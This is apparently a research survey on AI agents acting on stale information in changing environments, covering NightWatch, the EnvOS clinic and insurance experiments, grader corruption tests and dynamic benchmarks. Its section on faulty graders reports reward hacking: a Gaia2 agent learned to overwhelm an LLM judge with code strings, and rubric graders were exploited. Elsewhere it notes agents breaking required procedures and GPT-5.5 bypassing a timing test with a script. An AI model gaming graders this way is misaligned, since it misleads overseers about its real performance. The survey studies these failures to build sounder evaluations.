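On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, NightWatch reduced the time spent outside the main model's reasoning by 33%, from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task. It succeeded on 68.0% of tasks and the ordinary loop on 66.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Reasoning takes most of an agent's time, so the whole task became only 8% faster. With a smaller main model, time outside reasoning fell by 41% and total time by 11%. The cost of the main model's calls hardly changed, but NightWatch also needs a graphics processor for the small model.

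Almost all of this gain came from better waiting. On OSWorld, NightWatch interrupted the main model about once every two tasks and voided an action about once every 33 tasks. When Su and colleagues replaced it with a rule that only waited for the pixels to stop changing, the time spent outside reasoning was 179.8 seconds, compared with 113.1 seconds for NightWatch in a matching run.

The share of stale steps also fell, from 17.4% to 8.3%, or from about five per task to between two and three. Interrupts and voids were far too few to explain the drop. The likely reason is that a screenshot of an unfinished page becomes stale as soon as the page finishes loading, so an agent that waits for the right moment avoids both problems.

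The 17.4% also overstates the danger, because it counts every step with a noticeable change anywhere on the screen. A stricter measure counts only changes around the point where the agent acts. By that measure, the ordinary loop was out of date in 1.2% of targeted actions and NightWatch in 0.8%. This helps explain why agents with so many stale steps still completed most of their tasks.

### Mixed results on changing pages

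With NightWatch, the large main model's success rate on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of a little over two tasks per run. Individual runs varied by about as much, and the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs was 53.1% with or without NightWatch. With the smaller main model, the average success rate stayed at 34.7%. When the researchers rebuilt the ordinary fixed wait inside their own software, the success rate was 33.3%, six points below the original version with the same pause. Chance or small software differences can evidently shift the results by more than NightWatch did.

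The researchers then removed one intervention at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed | Seconds per task | Actions whose target had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NightWatch | 44.2% | 113.4 | 3.6% |
| Without wake (waits for still pixels) | 38.1% | 122.7 | 3.8% |
| Without interrupt | 30.6% | 133.1 | 4.2% |
| Without void | 36.1% | 132.6 | 15.9% |

The success rates again come from only 49 tasks with three runs each. The last column is more convincing because it measures actions on a target that had changed, which the void is meant to prevent. There were more than four times as many of these actions without the void.

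A larger watching model did worse. With a 27-billion-parameter model, which took 7.6 seconds per call, the agent completed 32.7% of the tasks. By the time such a model reports that the screen has settled, its observation may be out of date. Giving the main model more observations didn't help either. AOI, which adds frames captured between steps to the next observation, raised the cost of model calls on OSWorld by 52% with the large model, and the success rate was 63.0%.

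NightWatch rarely caused failures itself. Of the 149 tasks, the ordinary loop solved one in all three runs that NightWatch never solved, and NightWatch solved two in all three runs that the ordinary loop never solved. But both methods failed 21 of the 49 web tasks in every run. On those tasks, the main model took 9.1 seconds per step to generate its answer, and the message or game piece it needed often changed sooner. Starting again from the current screen doesn't make the model faster, and 53 of NightWatch's 63 runs on these tasks ended at the time limit.

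NightWatch is also better at detecting changes to an action's target than changes to the reason for the action. If the ticket price rises from $500 to $700, NightWatch won't interrupt the agent's reasoning, because the change is an ordinary content update rather than a dialog, an error or a new page. The check before the click compares close-ups of the area around the button, so the purchase goes ahead unless the price is in that area.

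NightWatch allows at most two interrupts and two voids per step so that a page that keeps changing can't block the agent forever. After two voids, going ahead is reasonable for a click that only opens a menu, but a harness should stop and ask the user before a purchase or a deletion.

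## Experiments that change a value after the agent has read it

A test needs evidence of what the agent saw and when the record changed, because the same failure can have different causes. If an agent books a patient into the wrong clinic, it may have relied on a page that had gone out of date. Or the session may have moved to another clinic before the agent opened the page, so that the agent saw the right clinic and still chose the wrong one. Or the session may never have moved, but the grading software marked the booking as if it had.

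*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes software that simulates a workplace with a clinic, an insurer, email and a calendar. The software changes one record while an agent is working and stores enough data to check the whole sequence later.

### Ruling out other explanations

Stale information explains a failure only if the test meets several requirements.

| Requirement | What a failure could mean otherwise |
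|---|---|
| The model received the old value | The agent guessed, or never looked |
| The value changed once, after that and before the agent committed | There was no outdated value to catch, or the agent caught one change and missed another |
| The task still had a correct solution | No agent could have succeeded |
| The agent could still open the source | The agent had no way to learn the new value |
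| The score comes from the committed record | The agent did the task correctly but described it badly |

EnvOS checks much of this before running any model, using scripts in place of the agent. A script that rereads the source after the change must succeed, which shows that the task is solvable. A script that acts on the old value must fail, which shows that the test can distinguish between the two behaviors.

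EnvOS separately logs the pages the server sends and the text and screenshots the harness passes to the model, because a page can leave the server without reaching the model. Even a complete log can't show that the model took in the value.

The project's own mistakes show how easily such a test goes wrong. In an early version, the value changed only if the agent revisited a page, so in 3 of 12 runs it never changed. In another run, the software scored a message about the provider's usage limit as a decision by the model. A later rule would have thrown out 25 genuine failures as invalid. Kadu and colleagues list 11 defects of this kind, and for seven of them the software had recorded a verdict on a model before anyone noticed the defect.

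### One booking from first page to score

The most detailed published trace comes from an earlier round of the clinic experiment, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent. The agent had to book Priya Sharma into an influenza vaccination session on 20 August 2026 at 15:00, find her email address in a mailbox and check her calendar for clashes. The task's instructions state that a sessions page lists each session's location, but they don't mention that a location might change.

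| What the agent does | What the page shows | Clinic in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the sessions page | Northgate Main | Northgate Main |
| Opens the booking form | Fields for the patient's details | Riverside Annexe |
| Chooses Northgate Main and goes on to the review page | A draft with Northgate Main and, below it, the session's current details with Riverside Annexe | Riverside Annexe |
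| Corrects the clinic, submits and confirms | An appointment at Riverside Annexe | Riverside Annexe |

The server changes the location while it handles the agent's request for the booking form, so an agent that rereads the sessions page just before opening the form will miss the change. Kadu and colleagues discovered this when their reference script failed, and they rewrote it to check again with the form already open. Many careful people would probably fail too, so failing doesn't show that an agent is unusually careless.

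After a run, EnvOS first checks that the model received the old location before it changed, and that the change happened exactly once. Otherwise, the run doesn't count. The researchers repeat a run if the provider's service failed, but they count it as a failure if the agent ran out of actions.

EnvOS then scores the run from the database. The clinic and time must be right, there must be exactly one new booking, and no other record may have changed. The agent must also have confirmed the appointment, and its final report must match the record. The agent gets no credit just for rereading the sessions page. Opus passed this run because it booked Riverside Annexe.

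### Three versions of the review page

For the main experiment, Kadu and colleagues generated 16 new bookings and gave each one to Opus 5 three times, with a different review page each time. One page showed only the draft, another added a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, and the third added the session's current location to the reminder and link. The session moved in every run, and the agent could always return to the sessions page.

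The researchers tested all three versions on the same bookings, so an unusually hard booking affects each version equally. Before the first run, they fixed the bookings, their order, the limit of 48 actions, the rules for excluding runs and the statistical test, so they couldn't adjust any of these to suit the results. They also varied which version came first.

Opus succeeded in 0 of 16 bookings with nothing added, 2 with the reminder and link, and 15 with the current location on the page.

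To compare the last two versions, the researchers used an exact sign test. It ignores the three bookings with the same result under both versions. The other 13 all succeeded with the location displayed and failed with only the reminder. If the display made no difference, each of those 13 would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of all 13 pointing the same way would be

p = 2 × (1/2)^13 ≈ 0.00024.

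The project ran twelve tests, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will produce a small p-value by chance. After correction for all twelve, this result's p-value is still only 0.0029. The reminder's advantage over no intervention comes from just two bookings (p = 0.5). With so few bookings, a modest benefit remains possible.

### Why the displayed location worked better than the reminder

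In all 14 failures with the reminder, Opus went ahead with the old location. It followed the link in 1 of the 16 runs. With the current location displayed, it never booked the old one and failed once, when it made no booking.

The simplest explanation is that after a reminder, the agent still has to decide that checking is worthwhile, leave the form, find the session and come back, whereas displaying the location saves it those steps. The display also puts "Riverside Annexe" on the same page as a draft with "Northgate Main", so the agent has a visible contradiction to resolve. Alternatively, the extra line may have made the whole panel more noticeable. Kadu and colleagues leave all of these explanations open because the experiment changed these factors together.

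The action limit can't have stopped the agent in the reminder runs, because the agent completed a booking each time, but it may still have been trying to save actions. Having the harness open the sessions page automatically would help separate the explanations. The agent would then see the new location without any effort, but not next to its own draft.

This fits the earlier results for DYNWEB's prompt warning and for the one-line file alert that Liu and colleagues tested. Whatever the explanation, software that already has the current value should show it on the page where the agent commits. A conditional write is still needed, because the session could move again before the agent clicks "Submit".

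### An insurance claim with a changing limit

The insurance experiment requires a calculation as well as a choice. The agent has to approve a claim for

approved amount = min(claimed − deductible, current limit),

where the limit comes from a policy page. In one of the ten test claims, a patient claims 2,769.51 with a deductible of 75, which leaves 2,694.51. When the agent reads the policy page, the limit is 1,550. As the agent opens the approval form, the limit rises to 3,050.

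The correct amount is now 2,694.51, the smaller of 2,694.51 and the new limit of 3,050. An agent that uses the old limit approves 1,550 and underpays the patient by 1,144.51. An agent that copies the new limit without doing the calculation approves 3,050 and overpays by 355.49.

With nothing added to the review page for this claim, Claude Sonnet 5 approved 1,550 about 43 seconds after the change, without reopening the policy page. Opus 5 reopened it and approved the correct amount, 2,694.51, after about 96 seconds. When the review page displayed the current policy, Sonnet also approved the correct amount.

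The table gives the number of successful runs for both experiments. The insurance experiment had no version with only a reminder.

| Task and model | Nothing added | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
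| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Across the three models, the agent requested the policy page again in 11 of the 30 insurance runs with nothing added. It succeeded in all 11 and failed in the other 19. This is expected, because the old limit gives a wrong amount in all ten claims and the new limit appeared only on the policy page.

The failures with the policy displayed had other causes. Sonnet approved the correct amount in all ten claims but failed once because it wrote text before its final result line, which the scoring rules don't allow. Gemini never approved a wrong amount either. In its five failures, it used up the 40 actions the task allowed before approving anything.

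Kadu and colleagues also ran a script that copies the displayed limit without calculating anything. When the review page showed the current policy, the script got seven of the ten claims right, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent did the calculation. Copying fails on the other three claims, which resemble the worked example. Opus and Sonnet solved all three, and Gemini solved one.

### Why Opus rechecked the policy but not the clinic

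The same model reread the source for every insurance claim but booked an outdated clinic 16 times out of 16. A likely reason is that the insurance instructions include a requirement to use the limit "as it stands when you approve" and a warning that an approval is final, while the clinic instructions contain nothing similar. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has run the clinic task with the insurance wording. That wording isn't enough to make every model reread the source, since Sonnet received the same insurance instructions and reread the policy in only one of its ten runs with nothing added.

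The way EnvOS calls the model may also matter. Each step is a new call that includes the current page, a list of the agent's earlier actions and its own notes of up to 300 characters each, but not earlier pages. By the time the agent approves a claim, its only record of the old limit is what it wrote down, perhaps "limit 1550". An agent that keeps the full conversation might be more likely to check the source again, or might trust the old page even more.

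The models also received their screenshots differently, though all of them had the page text. Gemini got each screenshot with the request, while the Claude models had to open an image file, and Sonnet did not open it in about a quarter of its steps. The insurance results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models.

The evidence for Sonnet's improvement is weaker than the evidence for the clinic result. Eight claims favoured the displayed policy and none went the other way, which gives p = 0.0078. Correcting for all twelve tests raises this to 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers chose those twelve tests after seeing the insurance results, and they treat the correction as an additional check. Five of the twelve belong to experiments that never started or didn't finish, including a clinic experiment with Sonnet that stopped after 21 of 51 runs. With only the seven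 completed tests, the same method would give about 0.04. The improvement is probably real, but ten claims with one run per version are too few to be sure. Gemini's five successes give p = 0.0625, and the researchers added that experiment after seeing the results for the Claude models.

These experiments compare review pages. Their figures don't measure how much harm the change itself did, because the value changed in both versions of every comparison. To measure that harm, researchers would have to run the same bookings and claims with no change. They did run a few controls in which nothing changed or only an unrelated record did, three for the clinic and four per model for insurance. The agents passed all of them, which suggests that the tasks are easy when the information is current.

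The results also don't show how often such changes affect agents in ordinary work. EnvOS always makes the change after the agent reads the value and before it commits, while a real clinic moves few sessions in the minute or two an agent takes to make a booking.

### Testing the grader with corrupted records

All these results depend on the grader, the software that decides whether a run counts and whether it succeeded. Kadu and colleagues tested the grader by altering stored records of real runs and checking whether it detected the alterations. For example, they moved the change in the value to before the agent had seen the old value, or added a second approval.

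The researchers had GPT-6 design the cases because, if they invented all the alterations themselves, they might think only of faults their software already catches. They gave it the written rules and a description of the stored files, but none of the code. The grader accepted all 10 intact records. Of the 26 corrupted ones, it caught 24 and gave no verdict on the other two because a file was missing. Simple programs that check only the raw logs accepted 19 of the 26.

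In a tougher test, an agent running an outside model, Gemini, wrote the program that produced the corrupted records, and the researchers ran it without reading it first. The grader caught 25 of 39 corrupted records and accepted 12 as clean, with no verdict on the other two. It also wrongly rejected 3 of 16 intact records. In one of the corrupted records it accepted, the final database showed a changed status for an unrelated appointment. The simple log checks caught only 4 of the 39 corrupted records.

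The researchers dispute 19 of the 56 verdicts that the Gemini agent expected. Three of those cases were identical to the original records. Among the corrupted records they don't dispute, the grader caught 25 of 29 and accepted two as clean. The comparison with the simple checks also needs caution, because many of the alterations affected data that those checks never read. In another set of clinic cases, limited to faults the simple program was meant to detect, the program and the full grader each caught 11 of 12, so the grader's main advantage is that it checks more things.

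In a test with 18 corrupted clinic records, one grading component rejected none of them. It replayed each stored run but reused the saved verdict, which the corruption had not changed. A separate program that judged each run's validity from the raw logs rejected 14. Graders, like agents, can evidently act on stale information, and the remedy for both is to check the source.

### When a faulty grader trains the agent

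Kadu and colleagues suggest using their environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks many times and is trained to repeat the behaviour that earns reward. They haven't yet trained a model this way. A grader that wrongly accepts one run in fifty changes an evaluation score by about two percentage points, but in training it also rewards whatever the agent did in that run, so the agent can learn to do it more often.

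*Gaia2* (2026) presents a benchmark whose simulated environment changes while the agent works. The paper reports that an agent in training learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. These overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, and it accepted wrong answers. The developers stopped the exploit by adding a check on the style of the output. They also tested their grader on altered versions of correct solutions, much as Kadu and colleagues did.

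A more accurate grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders of medical and science answers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments and the stronger one on 92%. When the weaker model supplied the reward, its scores rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores for the same answers improved much less and then levelled off. The gap was smaller with the stronger grader, but the panel still rejected some of the criteria that grader newly marked as met. EnvOS grades with ordinary code, which an agent can't persuade, but code can also have gaps, as with the unrelated appointment.

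Even a grader that reads the final record perfectly can reward an agent that skips required steps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct end state by breaking the required procedure. If a value stays the same during a task, an agent that never rechecks it gets full marks. Changing the value after the agent has read it exposes the missing check, because the agent then commits a wrong record.

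Training only on tasks where the value changes would create another loophole. An agent could learn to book a clinic other than the one it had read, without looking at the sessions page again. This loophole closes if training also includes runs where only an unrelated session moves, because the original clinic is still the right one in those runs.

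## Benchmarks with changing environments, and what frozen copies miss

Kadu and colleagues could move a clinic session between two of the agent's requests because they ran the clinic's software themselves. On a real clinic's website, they would have had to wait for the clinic to move a session. Researchers who test web and computer agents have to choose between live sites and copies that they control.

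### Frozen copies and live sites

The simplest frozen copy is a recording of the pages somebody visited during a task, as in Mind2Web. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, point out that an agent can't explore such a recording and can only follow the path the person took.

A working copy removes this restriction. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, for example, has 108 long computer tasks and 31 self-hosted web services that stand in for email, banking, team chat and other sites. The researchers control the starting state and can inspect the final one. They avoid live sites because layouts change, bot protection blocks agents, and nobody can recreate an account's history.

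A copied website changes only in the ways somebody has programmed. If the price in a copied shop never changes, an agent that rechecks it before buying uses an extra step and gains nothing, so ranking agents by cost or number of steps favours those that never recheck.

Xue and colleagues' Online-Mind2Web uses live sites instead, with 300 tasks on 136 websites. A language model lists the task's requirements, picks the relevant screenshots from the run, and judges whether the agent met the requirements, rather than comparing the result with a fixed answer. This method, WebJudge, agrees with human graders about 85% of the time. The researchers have promised to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty.

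WebJudge avoids expired answers, but it receives only the agent's screenshots and actions. If a price rises after the last screenshot that shows it, the judge has the same outdated evidence as the agent.

Live sites are also a poor place to measure how agents handle change. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that meaningful changes to websites usually take a long time, so researchers would have to repeat their experiments over long periods. The relevant fact may not change during a single run, and if it does, researchers usually have no record of when.

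Scores from different dates are hard to compare too. In the human evaluation by Xue and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator agent completed 61% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Later in 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 42.3% on the benchmark, achieved with the newer GPT-5. The two evaluations used different agent software, and the websites may have changed in the months between them, so the lower score doesn't show that models got worse.

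### Reference answers that expire

Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded path. Some tasks with outdated paths may still have been possible by another route.

*WebFovea* (2026) reports that in 13 of 100 public tasks on live sites, the reference answer did not match the site, either because the data had changed or because the answer used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Allowing for some overlap between these problems, even a perfect agent could have lost nearly 30 points.

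In a test of whether agents use current information, expired answers can also favour agents that rely on old information. An agent that reads the current figure gets no credit, while one that repeats an old figure from its training data may match the reference.

Researchers have dealt with expired tasks in different ways. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how developers changed WebVoyager, a popular live benchmark that its creators stopped maintaining. The developers of Browser-Use excluded 55 tasks as impossible, although many were only difficult. Another company, Skyvern, changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier.

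The choice of tasks can change a score considerably. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that the same agent had a success rate of 60.3% on all 643 WebVoyager tasks and 69.2% on a reduced set of 536. The researchers removed tasks because of the website or the wording, never because of the agent's result. Only 16 of the 107 removals were for outdated text. The automatic grader had accepted the agent's work on 17 of the removed tasks, so either some were still possible or the grader was too lenient.

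Several remedies make expiry easier to handle:

- *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer, so that others can see what the site showed at the time.
- *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its researchers to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals. They will also archive each old version of the benchmark, so that earlier scores remain interpretable.
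- *Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses a judging agent that can assess answers that vary over time.
- *WebLists* (2025) uses a separate grading script for each site and claims that the resulting measures don't deteriorate. But scripts that read web pages can break too, as about 5% of the stored question-answering programs described earlier did.

All of these keep a benchmark usable from one month to the next, but none of them changes a relevant fact while an agent is working.

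### Four benchmarks with built-in change

A self-hosted or simulated environment can change on a schedule and still start from the same state each time. Besides OSWorld 2.0, three benchmarks cover different kinds of change. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated cities, and *Gaia2* uses a simulated smartphone. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces DynaCU-Bench, a set of browser tasks.

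| Benchmark | What changes | When | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Messages add or correct instructions, or parts of the screen move | While the agent works | The final state, measured against an average of 27 checkpoints per task |
| LiveGeo | Traffic, weather, opening hours and availability | At set times on a simulated clock that advances with the agent's actions | The final decision and, depending on the task, the evidence for it and the response to changes |
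| Gaia2 | Events in apps, such as a friend's reply | On a simulated clock that also runs while the model generates text | Every action that changes data, including its order and timing |
| DynaCU-Bench | Page content, video, speech and other people's edits | In real time | The final state of the page in 93 of 100 tasks |

### OSWorld 2.0: new instructions and moving targets

*OSWORLD 2.0* distinguishes changes in meaning, which it calls "dynamic environment", from changes on the screen, which it calls "streaming interaction". Ten of its 108 tasks have the first label and six have the second.

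In one task with changes of meaning, the agent fills in a purchase order form using rules from a team chat. While it reads the requests, a message arrives with an exception for a camera. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier, so a form that followed the original rules is now wrong. Notifications in the corner of the screen alert the agent to new messages. Claude Opus 4.7 missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row in the form, an error unrelated to the messages.

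In one of the tasks with on-screen changes, the agent has to close a pop-up on a hotel booking site before it can choose a room. The pop-up keeps moving, so the close button is somewhere else by the time the click arrives.

The table gives the number of tasks in which each model met every checkpoint, with the average partial score in brackets. The last column gives both measures for the whole benchmark, as percentages.

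| Model | Changes of meaning | Changes on the screen | All 108 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (45.1%) | 2 of 6 (36.1%) | 13.9% (49.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (46.2%) | 3 of 6 (57.8%) | 13.0% (49.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 10 (22.0%) | 0 of 6 (4.7%) | 8.3% (41.5%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 0 of 10 (17.9%) | 0 of 6 (6.4%) | 4.6% (22.3%) |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0 of 10 (16.3%) | 0 of 6 (0.0%) | 2.8% (21.5%) |

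*OSWORLD 2.0* lists dynamic environments among the areas where agents are weakest. The partial scores support this, especially for Sonnet, but Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed the tasks with changes of meaning about twice as often as tasks overall. Three successes out of ten are too few to conclude much from either pattern. The benchmark also has no unchanged versions of these ten tasks, so the scores can't show how much the new messages added to the difficulty.

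The overall score is an even weaker measure of how well an agent handles change. An agent could ignore every incoming message, fail all ten of these tasks and still complete up to 91% of the benchmark.

Agents sometimes pass a task without facing the difficulty it was meant to test. In a browser game designed to test timing, GPT-5.5 wrote a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so it reached a passing score without having to act on a slightly old screenshot. XLANG Lab therefore reviewed the runs of three models and labeled each one "handled", "blocked" or "untested". A run is handled if the agent met the difficulty and dealt with it, and blocked if the agent failed because of it. It is untested if the agent never faced the difficulty, bypassed it (as in the browser game) or failed for another reason.

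### LiveGeo: the same task with and without changes

LiveGeo comes closer to measuring the effect of change, because 149 of its tasks have both a static and a changing version. The two versions start from the same state with the same request. In the changing version, scheduled events make the original solution invalid and a different one valid. For example, the best restaurant for a group dinner becomes unavailable, and another extends its opening hours.

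Zhou and colleagues ran nine models on a static version and two changing ones. In the first changing version, only facts relevant to the task change. In the second, unrelated changes happen too. They also ran three of the models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) on a version that gives the agent a full list of the relevant changes.

| Version | Success, nine models | Success, three models |
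|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| Relevant changes, listed for the agent | Not tested | 16.3% |
| Relevant changes, which the agent must discover | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Relevant and unrelated changes | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The three models scored 14.7 percentage points lower when they had to discover the changes than on the static version. They lost 5.6 of those points even when given the full list of changes, so the remaining 9.1, or about three fifths, came from having to find the changes themselves. Part of the drop may be due to stricter scoring, because changing tasks are also scored on whether the agent rechecked and revised its decision.

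The agents' search behaviour helps explain the rest. Depending on the model, agents made about 72% to 95% of their information queries in the first third of the available simulated time. Adding unrelated changes didn't make them search later. The agent went on to query what had changed in only 20.6% of the runs that reached a relevant change, and in 18.0% when there were also unrelated changes.

In 31.1% of runs where the agent had already looked up the affected information, it never checked again. If this figure and the 20.6% cover the same runs, the agent had looked up that information in at most about 30% of them. Many of the failures would then come from the agent never inspecting the information rather than from relying on a stale observation.

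Agents on average observed less than 30% of the relevant changes, however many queries they made in total. They needed to query the right thing after it had changed. Gemini 3.7 Flash made about three times as many queries as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success rate did fall less, from 26.2% to 14.1%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 18.1% to 2.7%. Across the nine models, those that queried later tended to succeed more often, but that may be only because better models also query later.

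Changes in the environment hurt trip planning less than most other kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an agent planning a journey sees new traffic conditions whenever it asks for a route, without having to decide to check for them. Similarly, the agent in the clinic example saw the new location during its normal work because the review page displayed it.

Agents observed every relevant change in only 14.1% of runs. In those runs, they described the changes correctly 76.7% of the time but made the correct final decision only 43.1% of the time. In 36.4% of those runs, they described the changes correctly but still made the wrong decision.

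### Gaia2: a clock that doesn't wait

LiveGeo's clock advances with the agent's actions, whereas in *Gaia2* the time a model takes to generate its answer counts as well. A slow model can miss a deadline that a faster one would meet with the same plan. If the model's provider has an outage, the developers pause the clock so the delay doesn't count against it.

The simulated phone has twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. In one scenario, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In another, the agent asks colleagues who will order a taxi and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. Another set of scenarios adds random tool errors and irrelevant events, such as spam emails.

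In the published results, which cover models from 2025, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort did best, succeeding in 42% of scenarios overall but failing on time-sensitive ones. The overall figure includes scenarios about searching and resolving ambiguous requests, so it doesn't measure how agents cope with change.

By default, the software notifies the agent of important events before its next step, so the agent learns of the friend's reply without opening the messages app. Gaia2 therefore tests whether an agent responds correctly and in time more than whether it checks for changes unprompted.

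### DynaCU-Bench: pages that move between screenshots

The 100 tasks in DynaCU-Bench require information that a single screenshot can't provide. They fall into ten families, including rotating displays, live dashboards, messages that vanish after a few seconds, and documents that someone else is editing. Four families depend on speech, such as a phone call or a meeting. An agent that can't hear fails those tasks because it never receives the information, rather than because its information is out of date.

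Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model Li and Shi tested, completed 38 tasks with one screenshot per step. It completed 82 with their AOI system, which adds captured frames, transcribed speech and the model's own notes on what it has seen. Two repeat runs gave 78 and 76.

Both agents also attempted 50 silent control tasks, such as forms and calculations, on pages that never change. The ordinary agent completed 43 and AOI completed all 50, although AOI captured only seven extra frames across the whole set. AOI also gives the model a list of page elements and a structured record of earlier steps, which evidently helps even when the page doesn't change. On the dynamic tasks, this format accounted for 19 of the 44 additional successes without any extra frames or sound. A system can therefore improve on a dynamic benchmark partly for reasons unrelated to how it handles change.

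The control uses different tasks from the dynamic set, so it shows that AOI does no harm on static pages but not how much harder a given task becomes when the page changes. LiveGeo's matched versions can show that difference.

The 44.2% that Su and colleagues reported for NightWatch comes from 49 of these tasks, so it isn't comparable with scores on all 100.

A correct answer also may not prove that an agent read everything it needed to. In one published run, the agent had to count how many of five rotating reviews contained the word "excellent". It answered "2" after three steps and passed. The notes that Li and Shi print mention only four of the reviews, one of them partly visible. The last note is cut short, so the agent may have seen the fifth review too, but a grader that checks only the answer would accept "2" either way.

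### Pop-ups and other interruptions

An interruption can hide the target, intercept a click or change the task. The moving pop-up in OSWorld 2.0 and the vanishing messages in DynaCU-Bench test whether an agent can keep up with changes on the screen. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which pop-ups lowered agents' task success by 47%.

A pop-up that stays in place is a simpler test than a change that disappears between screenshots, because the next screenshot shows it. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) draws this distinction between its own benchmark and two earlier ones, GUI-Robust and D-GARA. The earlier benchmarks add unexpected situations, but the agent can still see everything relevant at each step. The new one has 149 desktop tasks with intermediate states that an agent can miss between observations.

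*DynaRev* (2026) presents 181 web tasks in which the user revises the goal partway through, by adding a requirement or replacing an earlier one. Some revisions apply only if a stated condition holds. The user tells the agent about each revision, so the agent has to work out which earlier results still count but doesn't have to discover the change. A high score would therefore show that an agent can revise a plan, but not that it would notice a change nobody mentioned, such as a price rise.

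### Passing by luck and failing after a check

LiveGeo's group dinner is a small example. At first, restaurant A meets every requirement and restaurant B closes too early. While the agent is working, A becomes unavailable and B extends its hours. Suppose there is also a restaurant C, which is always too far away for one guest. Here are four possible runs.

| Run | What the agent does after the change | Choice | Final decision correct? | Looked again? |
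|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks A, then finds that B is now open late enough | B | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Nothing (it chose B at the start because it overlooked the closing time) | B | Yes | No |
| 3 | Checks A, then switches to C without checking the distance | C | No | Yes |
| 4 | Nothing (it chose A at the start) | A | No | No |

Grading by the final state gives runs 1 and 2 the same score, although run 2 passed only because the change happened to cancel out a mistake. Grading by whether the agent looked again gives runs 1 and 3 the same score, although run 3 would send a guest to a restaurant that is too far away. To recognise a correct revision, the grader needs the agent's first choice, the new information it received and its final choice, in that order, and only run 1 has all three.

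Even that measure can miss an agent that deliberately waits until the last moment to choose. Such an agent may get the right answer from a fresh observation without revising a decision, so a grader should accept either a revision or a check of the current state before the agent commits.

Final-state scoring is still necessary because users care whether they get a suitable restaurant. The other measures help predict whether the agent would do as well next time. If B had kept its old hours and another restaurant had become available, run 2 would have failed.

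### Counting unneeded queries

An agent could get a perfect score for rechecking the environment by rereading everything before every action. A useful evaluation therefore also counts queries, and it can identify unneeded ones by running the same task in an environment that doesn't change.

If the change is silent, though, an agent can't check only when it needs to. Until it looks again, it receives the same observations whether or not anything has changed, so

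Pr(looks again | changed) = Pr(looks again | unchanged).

An agent that always catches a silent change must also check every time nothing has happened. It is fairer to weigh the total time, steps or tokens spent on checking against the errors it prevents than to count each unneeded check as a mistake. If the environment gives a signal, such as a notification, the agent can check more often when something has changed than when nothing has, and a good agent should check more often after a relevant signal than after spam.

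In Gaia2, each query uses simulated time, so an agent that checks too often can miss a deadline, although the benchmark doesn't penalise extra reading directly. OSWorld 2.0 limits the number of steps in each run, so an agent that checks too much on a long task can run out of steps. Researchers can't tell from either method which queries were unnecessary.

### Which benchmarks can tell the runs apart

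LiveGeo's records can be used to distinguish all four dinner runs. It stores every query and answer with the state of the simulated city at that moment, so researchers can see whether the agent asked about A or B after the change. For some tasks, the score also requires the agent's history to contain evidence supporting its decision, and run 2 would lack that evidence. The static versions provide a baseline for the number of queries.

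EnvOS could separate them as well, because Kadu and colleagues log visits to the source page as well as the committed record.

The final-state score of OSWorld 2.0 would not distinguish run 1 from run 2, but a person reading the runs could label the first "handled" and the second "untested". Gaia2 checks whether actions follow the events they depend on. In the property scenario, an agent should fail if it moved the appointment to the right time before the friend had suggested that time. But the score covers only actions that change data, so it would not show whether an agent that acted after the friend's reply had read the reply.

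Without the underlying logs, researchers can't tell a careful success from a lucky one using the final page states in DynaCU-Bench, the outcome tests in DYNWEB or the graded replies in STALE. On a live benchmark such as Online-Mind2Web, they would need both complete logs of the agent's work and an independent record of the website during the run. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether an agent that never rechecked the site had missed a change or the site had stayed the same.
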